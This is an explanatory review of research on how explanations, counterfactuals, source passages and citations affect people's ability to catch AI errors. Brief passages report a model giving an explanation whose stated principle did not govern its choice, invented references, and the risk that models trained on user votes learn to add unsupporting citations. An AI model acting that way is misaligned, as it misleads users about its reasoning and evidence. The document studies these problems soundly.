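A counterfactual explanation states what the model would have done with a different input. This gives users a claim they can test, which a chart of feature weights does not. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In its example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000.

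### The smallest change that flips the answer

Let *x* be the input, *f*(*x*) the model's output and *y*′ the output the person wanted. The ideal counterfactual is the input *x*′ closest to *x* for which the model returns *y*′. Wachter and colleagues search for the *x*′ that minimises:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The squared term penalises an output that misses *y*′, and *d* measures the distance from the original input. The search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Wachter and colleagues put pounds and years on a common scale by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. They add up the results to get *d*.

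Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender's model works in thousands of pounds and approves any loan with a score of zero or more:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 60

An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores 60 − 30 − 60 = −30, so the model refuses the application. Raising the income to £45,000 would bring the score to zero, and so would clearing the debts. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, the rise in income has a distance of 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 and clearing the debts has a distance of 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. The system therefore reports the rise in income, which has the smaller distance. If the median absolute deviation for debt were £8,000, clearing the debts would have a distance of only 1.25, and the system would report that instead. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several counterfactuals are often more helpful than the single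 closest one.

In all these cases, the system selects which change to report. A what-if tool instead lets users change any input and see how the output changes. They no longer have to rely on the system's report of a change's effect, but they do have to think of a change worth trying.

### What a flip proves

A loan officer who types in £45,000 and sees an approval has verified only a claim about the model, just as the fact-checker did by typing in "an eighth". Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes a belief, which "need not reflect reality".

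When changing an input flips the model's answer, the flip is evidence about the case only if the user knows how the answer should respond to that change. Suppose another lender's model approves a loan for someone with debts of £10,000. The officer lowers the debts to £8,000, changes nothing else, and the model refuses the loan. Owing less should not make anyone a worse risk, so the two answers can't both be right. The test doesn't show which is wrong, but it gives the officer a good reason to examine the approval.

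The flip at £45,000 doesn't reveal that kind of problem. A higher income makes repayment easier, so a good model would respond this way, but so would a model with an income threshold that is far too high. The officer would need to know what the threshold should be, and the test can't show that.

The same counterfactual could still lead the officer to an error in the file by showing that the recorded income should be checked against evidence such as the applicant's payslip. If the payslip shows £48,000, the recorded income is wrong and the mistake changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues mention that counterfactuals can guide people to inaccuracies in their data in this way.

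People may also object to a prediction depending on a particular feature at all. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, using data that tends to produce bias against black students. For one black student, the network would have predicted an average grade if the student's admission-test score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had been white. That gives the student grounds to contest the prediction. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. The counterfactuals for the white students in the example never changed their race, although the same network made their predictions. A what-if tool could let the user test the effect of race by changing nothing else.

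### Scoring stroke patients' movements

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew tested stated counterfactuals on seven therapists and ten laypeople. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and scored the quality of the movement before and after seeing the AI's output.

Everyone used two versions of the system. One showed a chart of the three features that most influenced the AI, such as the range of elbow movement. The other also gave written counterfactuals, such as how much smaller two joint measurements would have to be for the AI to change its rating from full to limited range of motion. With each version, the AI was right on three cases and wrong on five.

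With counterfactuals, participants made 29 more correct decisions out of 136, or 21%. Lee and Chew call this a 21% reduction in overreliance, but it is a net figure, because participants rejected 39 more wrong outputs and also 10 more correct ones. The rates below are calculated from Lee and Chew's counts.

| Change when the system added counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 11 more out of 35 (+31 points) | 28 more out of 50 (+56 points) |
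| Right outputs rejected | 6 more out of 21 (+29 points) | 4 more out of 30 (+13 points) |

The therapists became more sceptical of right and wrong outputs by almost the same amount, so there is little sign that counterfactuals helped them tell the two apart. The laypeople did get better at telling them apart, which is surprising if the benefit depends on knowing how the answer should change when the input changes. With so few participants, either pattern could be due to chance.

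Comparing people's scores with and without the AI also suggests a smaller benefit. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's scores fell by 18.0 points out of 100 after they saw its output with the chart alone, and by 14.0 with counterfactuals. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. These comparisons account for how well people did unaided, but the rejection counts do not, so some of the large gap in rejections may have existed before anyone read a counterfactual.

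Suspicion also helps when an AI is wrong on five cases out of eight. If the same changes in rejection rates held for an AI that was right nine times out of ten, adding counterfactuals would lower people's accuracy by about 13 points. With counterfactuals, participants' average trust in the system was 45 out of 100, compared with 74 with the chart, and each decision took 75 seconds instead of 57. Lee and Chew think that counterfactuals make people review the AI's output more analytically. The extra time is consistent with that, but having more text to read would also explain it.

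### Letting users change the input

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran a much larger test of what-if tools in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. Each task had 1,296 participants, split evenly between six conditions, and each person judged 20 cases.

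In the interactive version, participants could use sliders and menus to change a defendant's age, race or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. The static version showed the AI's prediction with coloured highlights. Participants who used the interactive version were no more accurate than those who used the static one, and they accepted about as many of the AI's wrong predictions. On the pretrial task they accepted more wrong predictions than any other group, though not significantly more than people with static highlights. But in both tasks about defendants, people were more likely to call the AI's help useful if they used the interactive version.

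One likely reason is that participants didn't know how changing a defendant's details should affect the prediction. In a pilot study, one participant objected that the AI treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be real, because people facing serious consequences may restrain themselves. If so, a participant who changed the offence and saw the prediction move in an unexpected direction would have wrongly concluded that the AI was at fault.

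This can't be the whole explanation, because people have a much better idea of what a surgeon's biography should contain, and interaction didn't help on that task either. The tool may have been too limited, since users could only delete words. Removing "surgery" might change the AI's answer whether or not the original answer was right.

People may also not know what to do with such a tool. Some of the 15 pilot participants barely touched it, while others played with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In the main experiment, participants who had used the interactive version were more likely to name race and sex as major influences on their own predictions of reoffending. Liu and colleagues worry that experimenting with these features may reinforce people's biases.

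Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared stated counterfactuals with two kinds of feature explanation, with similar cases, and with no explanation. 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then with the AI. In a pilot, 83% of people reported knowing more about reoffending than about forests. The effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks, but even on reoffending, counterfactuals did not seem to help people match their trust to the AI's reliability. People can feel familiar with a subject without knowing how one defendant's risk should change with age.

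*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that name a single value with counterfactuals that give a range. For a loan, the range might be "£45,000 to £60,000" instead of "£45,000". Only the ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than they did without an explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features. The researchers treated reliance as a sign of trust, so this result is not evidence that ranges help people catch errors.

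### Predicting what the model will do next

Researchers also use changed inputs to measure how well people understand a model. They test simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the model's output on an input they haven't seen it answer. An explanation that describes what drives the model should improve these predictions, so simulatability is a practical test of the explanation's faithfulness.

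Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

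The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but at other times they misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

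Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker model's by about 30. The AI predictions matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, so these gains may not carry over to people.

That caution applies to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who used only AI predictors but tested 18 models. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from data on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

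normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer delivered roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could supply. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage of a model's own explanations, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings.

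Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A user couldn't tell from the explanation alone that the stated principle did not determine the choice. Trying the swap would reveal this, but not which choice was right.

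### A predictable model can still be wrong

Mayne and colleagues count a prediction as correct when it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is false. An explanation can therefore get a perfect score without helping anyone catch a mistake. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone who earns less than £45,000, and its explanation states this rule. A loan officer can now predict every refusal. But if 70 of every 100 refused applicants would have repaid, the officer still can't tell which 70. Conversely, someone who checks an AI's path through a maze can know the path is right without knowing how the AI will do on the next maze.

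Knowing the rule is useful when the officer has information that the model lacks. For example, an applicant who earns £30,000 may have a signed contract for a job that pays £50,000. An officer who knows that the refusal depends on current income can see that the contract matters and set the refusal aside.

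## Source passages shown beside an answer

Several experiments have compared source passages with written explanations, and they are the most direct tests of whether checkable evidence helps people catch errors.

### Finding and choosing the passages

A system of this kind usually searches for documents, picks the passages that seem most relevant, writes reasoning about them and gives a verdict. Designers can show the user all of this or only the passages.

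Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a system to check sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). The system splits a sentence into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each. In one example, it found a page that lists 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries and another that recommends 40 mg a day for adults. Anyone who sees both figures can tell, without reading the system's reasoning, that strawberries are a good source. A program also checked that every quotation matched the search results word for word. This rules out invented quotations, but the system could still choose unreliable or irrelevant ones.

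Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, used a much simpler method. They searched a single article with BM25, a standard formula that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query contained the AI's answer, so a wrong answer affected which paragraphs the user saw. For example, one study had used camera traps, but the wrong answer was drones with thermal-imaging cameras. A search for that answer favours paragraphs that mention cameras, which may well contain the correct answer. A wrong answer that shares no words with the correct one is less likely to retrieve the paragraph that refutes it.

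When an AI bases its answer on retrieved passages, that evidence tends to be weakest when the AI is most likely to be wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, or nearly 1,900 words. For 81.5% of claims, these contained every sentence a reader needed. ChatGPT, which used the same paragraphs, judged 80.4% of those claims correctly but only 67.6% of the others. People who read the paragraphs also did worse when a necessary sentence was missing.

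### Sentences the AI was unsure about

Jain and colleagues tested their system on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The system checked each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for online workers who did their own research.

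On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the system was right 60.5% of the time, worse than people working alone. The main experiment compared ways of helping people with these sentences. One group had no help, and nine others saw different parts of the system's output. Each group had about 72 people, who could also search the web.

| What people saw with the sentence | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
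|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected passages | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. If *e* is people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, then 0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × *e* = 69.8%, so *e* is about 45%.

With passages alone, people did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this rare, because most kinds of help improve results in one case and worsen them in the other. But the 2.5-point gain when the AI was wrong could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the passages exposed errors people would otherwise have missed.

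Adding reasoning and verdicts to the passages helped more when the AI was right, but considerably lowered accuracy when it was wrong. The evidence for this harm (*p* < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that passages improved overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). The latter result was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and nine comparisons will fairly often produce one such result by chance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between passages alone and the full output.

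Selected passages improved accuracy in this experiment, and the selection probably mattered. People who saw only the raw search results were right 68.7% of the time, about the same as people with no help. Every kind of help made people slower than they were alone, and the raw search results took the longest to use.

In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts still made them worse at judging sentences the AI had got wrong, even though a larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. Showing people two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts avoided this harm, but that group had the lowest overall accuracy, at 64.9%.

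### Answers taken from an article

Participants in Jain and colleagues' experiment could search the whole web. Irons and colleagues gave their participants a narrower task, in which one article contained everything they needed. For each of three news articles about threatened animals, an AI had filled in five fields, including the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding. The 162 participants judged whether each answer was correct.

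One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest, and the last saw a language model's explanation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The last two rows of percentages in this table come from the formulas for the error detection rate and the share of right answers accepted.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
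| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Error detection rate | 73.7% | 80.7% | 40.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 90.9% | 84.1% | 98.1% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw explanations missed about three errors in five, compared with one in five for people who saw passages. Irons and colleagues analysed the wrong answers separately and confirmed that the explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. The calculated rates are slightly uncertain because the 30% is an average. If the true share were 29% or 31%, the rate for passages would change by about one percentage point. The seven-point lead of passages over the full article is much less certain than the lead of both over explanations.

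People who saw passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those who saw the full article and 2% for those who saw the explanation. Irons and colleagues suspect that people tended to reject an answer when the passages didn't fully confirm it. This is most likely with answers that summarise a whole article. One article reported that giving predators food cut their attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%, and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. A reader whose passages contained only one of these results couldn't confirm an answer that gave both. For short answers such as a location, the type of help made no clear difference to accuracy.

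The explanation was an especially hard test of people's vigilance. The researchers told the model to justify the answer it was given, though it sometimes argued that a wrong answer was wrong. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants could not open the article, so they had no independent way to check the second AI's opinion. They trusted this opinion no more than other participants trusted the passages, but it still raised their trust in the AI that wrote the answers, to 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.3.

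The errors may also have been unusually easy to expose with a passage. The AI's real answers were all correct, so the researchers had it invent plausible mistakes. One invented answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, which any paragraph that mentions Scotland would refute. An AI's real mistakes can be subtler, such as a correct percentage attached to the wrong group of animals.

### Adding passages or withholding the verdict

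People who see only source passages catch more errors than people who see only an AI's explanation. This could be because the passages give them evidence or because they don't see the AI's conclusion.

Si and colleagues ran the comparison that comes closest to separating the two. They asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, and ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. Four of the five groups fit into a simple grid. These are their accuracies on claims that ChatGPT got wrong:

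| | No verdict or explanation | ChatGPT's verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 49% | 35% |
| Ten passages | 54% | 43% |

Withholding the AI's verdict and explanation raised accuracy more than adding source passages did. Withholding them raised accuracy by 14 points when people had no passages and by 11 points when they did. Adding passages raised accuracy by 5 points when people had no verdict or explanation and by 8 points when they had both. Each group had only 16 people, so these estimates are rough. The 14-point gain was statistically significant, but the 8-point gain was not.

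The results look very different for claims that ChatGPT got right. Passages alone raised people's accuracy from 61% to 79%, and the verdict with its explanation raised it to 87%, with or without passages. In both this study and Jain and colleagues' experiment, passages helped mostly when the AI was right. The AI's conclusion helped even more in those cases but hurt when the AI was wrong.

People who saw both the passages and the explanation did use the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for passages alone and one minute for the explanation alone. When they correctly overruled ChatGPT, they most often said they had relied on the passages. But they were 11 points less accurate on ChatGPT's errors than people who had only the passages, though with such small groups, a gap of this size could be chance.

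An explanation can also contain evidence against its own verdict. One true claim stated, in flowery language, that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but then named a place in Massachusetts where he died and a cemetery in New York where he was buried. Among people who saw only the explanation, contradictions like this accounted for 40.7% of the correct decisions to overrule ChatGPT.

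The grid treats the verdict and the written reasons as one thing, but Jain and colleagues also tested them separately. Showing people a verdict with either a confidence score or passages and reasoning made them significantly worse at judging the AI's errors. A verdict alone did not have a significant effect, and neither did passages with reasoning but no verdict. However, at least one of these non-significant drops was almost as large as the significant drop from a verdict with a confidence score, so the data do not show that a verdict is harmful only when something appears to support it.

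Irons and colleagues' results show that people can catch errors when they can see the AI's answer. Everyone in their study saw the answer, and the group with passages still caught about four in five errors. The sentences in Jain and colleagues' experiment were also AI answers, and people saw them in every condition. The researchers withheld the assistant's opinion of the sentence. Both studies are therefore better evidence against adding a second AI's opinion than against showing people the answer they have to check.

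A fact-checking tool can show source passages without a verdict and still be useful, because the user already has a claim to judge. If a chatbot showed the passages without an answer, it would be a search engine, and the user would no longer be making an AI-advised decision.

Withholding the verdict can also lower people's overall accuracy when the AI is usually right. If the accuracies in Jain and colleagues' experiment held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 82% of the time with the full output (0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 45%) and 78% of the time with passages alone (0.9 × 79.3% + 0.1 × 64%). At those accuracies, the full output gives higher overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. People still miss more of the AI's errors with the full output, 55% compared with 36%.

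These accuracies come from sentences the AI found difficult, so they may not hold for easier ones. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays worked better than passages when the AI was more confident. Whether to withhold the verdict therefore depends partly on whether a missed error is worse than other mistakes. A newsroom, for example, might accept doubting a few more true claims to avoid printing a false one.

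### Dividing the work, and what practice changes

The AI's confidence can also determine whether the AI or people decide. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was above 62%. Several people rated each of the other 280 sentences, and the most common rating became the final decision.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
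| AI when confident, otherwise people without help | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with passages | 91.3% |

Both combinations achieved complementary performance. The gains look small because people judged only 14.6% of the sentences. On those sentences, the most common rating from people who saw the passages was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. A 24-point improvement on 14.6% of the sentences raises overall accuracy by about 3.5 points.

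However, the two-point advantage of passages is doubtful. The people with passages took part in a later wave open to everyone from the earlier ones, so many of them had more practice than the people without help. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which may slightly inflate the results for both combinations.

In a final wave, both groups came from the same pool of practised raters. Combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with passages. On the 280 difficult sentences, people without help were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the main experiment. Individual raters with passages had done only slightly better, at 75.1%, in the earlier wave that produced the 91.3% result. Much of the apparent benefit of passages in that result could therefore have come from practice.

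The practised raters may have gained nothing from passages because they had learned to find good sources themselves. A similar explanation would fit the Wikipedia experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where highlighting an answer did not help people who could find it quickly. But seeing the AI's conclusions could still make practised raters less accurate. The full output with a confidence score significantly lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

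### Documents that everyone could open

Evidence can help only if people read it, and most participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment did. The two documents for each claim opened within the same screen. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

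They still used 35.7% of the AI's wrong predictions, along with 73.4% of the right ones. In one case, the AI judged with 73% certainty that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis by Warren's co-author Jingyi Sun, reprints the documents for this claim. One of them states that the problem affects most brands but "not all tea bags", which refutes the claim. The text comes from a company that sells plastic-free tea bags, so a careful reader might have questioned its reliability. The researchers told participants to assume that all the documents were reasonably reliable, and left out the names of the sources. Some participants still tried to guess how credible a document was, and took statistics as a good sign.

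The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's predictions. The figures below are for wrong predictions.

| What participants saw besides the documents, verdict and certainty | Wrong predictions used |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 32.1% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 39.5% |
| No written reasons | 35.5% |

Warren and colleagues suggest that written explanations need not cause overreliance when people can easily check them against documents. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show what effect the documents had. The thesis acknowledges that the documents may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations and so masked differences between them.

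People read less when they were given written reasons. Among participants who had none, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The extra reading was not associated with significantly better use of the AI's predictions, perhaps because the written reasons quoted the relevant parts of the documents. People who trusted the system more tended to use the documents less.

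The 35.7% is also not directly comparable with the other experiments' results, because someone who chose to do more research avoided the AI's mistake but might not have known it was one. Participants also chose to do more research for 26.6% of the correct predictions, where the caution was unnecessary.

### Research papers for doctors

Doctors already use published research to check each other's advice. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), a study led by Qian Yang of Cornell University, reports this habit and presents an AI tool designed around it. The tool uses the language model GPT-3 to find evidence in the medical literature. Its screen shows, in order, the patient's history and test results, the AI's suggested diagnosis and treatment, and relevant studies with a short summary of each (*When do doctors trust the AI's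 recommendation*, 2023).

The approach deliberately departed from explaining how the algorithm works or what data its developers trained it on. According to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*, Yang said such explanations were not enough for doctors. An earlier project, *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), had similarly argued that literature could complement systems that draw their conclusions from patient data.

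Doctors preferred the research evidence to an explanation of the AI's inner workings, but this does not show that they rejected more of the AI's wrong suggestions. Chen and colleagues compared highlights with examples and found that people do not always prefer the help that serves them best.

A research paper is also less direct evidence than a passage that states the answer. A trial can show that a drug works for patients with pneumonia, but the doctor still has to examine the scan and test results to determine whether this patient has it. Papers are therefore likely to be more useful for checking a suggested treatment than a suggested diagnosis. A doctor who reads only a model-written summary of a paper also has to trust the model.

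Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that AI systems that give reasons can increase clinicians' trust but may also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much. Experienced clinicians may benefit less from AI support than less experienced ones, though the results were inconsistent. Jain and colleagues' practised raters also gained less from help, although practice at rating sentences is very different from clinical experience. The review's warning concerns AI that gives reasons, so it does not show whether doctors would catch more errors if they had the underlying research instead.

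## Links and citations that users have to open

AI search tools and chatbots increasingly cite their sources, but usually only with a link or a numbered marker that the user has to click. A citation gives the user evidence only if they open it and the source is real and supports the claim.

### Links under a chatbot's answers

Kim and colleagues tested whether links help people catch errors. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Every participant saw each version once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could click the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

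| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Error detection rate | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Rating of Theta's justification when it was wrong (1–7) | Minutes spent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 | 5.51 | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 | 3.90 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 | 5.44 | 1.44 |

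People accepted more of Theta's answers, right or wrong, when they came with explanations. When the answers came with links alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The increase for right answers was not significant by itself, but the difference between the links' effects on right and wrong answers was (*p* = 0.002).

People who saw only links still missed more than two thirds of the errors. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. As a result, Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones, and people with no help accepted the wrong ones more often.

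Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit when the AI's answer was wrong. But if the same rates held for an AI that was right nine times out of ten, people would be right 74% of the time with links and an explanation, and 69% of the time with links alone.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half the total. People caught 30.3% of the errors when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent.

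### Checking the links or just seeing them

Participants clicked a link in only 25.8% of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one. The benefit might therefore have come from the presence of the links and not from what they led to. The error detection rates help to separate these possibilities:

- 37.0% when people opened a link
- 24.2% when they had links but opened none
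- 19.5% when they had no links

Links raised the error detection rate by about eight percentage points. Roughly 4.4 of those points came from the quarter of cases in which people opened a link, and 3.5 from the rest. This calculation assumes that both groups would have caught 19.5% of errors without links, which is doubtful because people chose whether to click, and those who clicked may already have been suspicious. The difference in detection rates between cases with unopened links and cases without links is also small enough to be due to chance.

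People who left the links unopened showed no sign of catching fewer errors than people without links, so the sight of links alone doesn't seem to have made people accept errors. But when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90, although most people never opened one. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and one called their absence a "red flag".

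People who opened a link still missed 63% of the errors. A link to a whole page adds to the effort of checking because the user has to find the relevant sentence. An explanation may also discourage people from opening links. When the answer was wrong, participants opened links in 27.9% of cases without an explanation and 22.1% with one, though this pattern was only marginally significant across all answers. Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the explanation, but they did not test this.

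The links were also better than many that people see in practice. The researchers took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. So Theta's wrong answers could appear above links to pages that refuted them. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links would presumably not help, and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

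### How rarely people click

People probably check even less in everyday use. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. They clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

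They also clicked ordinary results less often, on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and individual habits, but the study was observational, so it can't show that the summaries caused it.

The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers collected the search pages in April, so some summaries may have differed from the ones users saw, and they counted clicks on only the first three sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, so the count may have missed some clicks. Google objected that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Even if the true rate were several times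 higher, people would still leave nearly all of these citations unopened.

Leaving sources unopened isn't always careless, because many searches are too trivial to check. But rates from experiments are a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, they opened sources 63.8% of the time, more than twice the rate in the online experiment. When Warren and colleagues put documents on the same screen as the verdict, nearly all their participants opened at least one.

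### Citations as a sign of credibility

A citation that nobody opens can still make an answer seem more reliable. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some people saw reference links with the answers and others did not. The researchers also randomly varied whether the links were valid or faulty (broken, invented or otherwise wrong).

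Links made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them with a friend. Invalid links had the same effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree, and it was not significant for every subject. For example, links clearly raised trust in answers about inflation but not in those about vaccines.

Links also led people to click more and spend longer on each answer. The experiment shows that people can trust an answer with an invalid link as much as one with a valid link. But it measured trust in a fixed set of answers, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones or how many errors they would accept.

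Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote each answer before a program searched Google for pages to cite, so the answers were not based on those pages. People saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the user hovered over it. Some participants got irrelevant addresses, which the program took at random from other people's questions.

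Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that irrelevant citations raised it by 0.27 points less. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but by their estimates the increase is only about 0.13 points, and the true effect may be zero.

It is also unclear why irrelevant citations would lower trust by that much. People hovered over a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and in the rest they couldn't have known that the addresses were irrelevant. The two groups may have differed by chance, especially since the analysis treats the ten ratings from each person as independent. Li and Aral's much larger experiment is better evidence that people trust citations without checking them.

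People also seem to prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI search systems, and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

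Users voted for the answer they liked better, which wasn't necessarily the more accurate one. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 in predicting these votes and irrelevant citations had a weight of 0.27, where zero would mean no relationship. Contradicting citations had no clear relationship with the votes. These are correlations, but a model trained on votes like these could still learn to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

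### Whether the source is genuine

The most obvious failure is a source that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues cite a medical case study in which ChatGPT made up references. A source can also exist but not be independent evidence. In an audit described in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the distinct sources the four systems cited, a detector classed about 16% as AI-generated.

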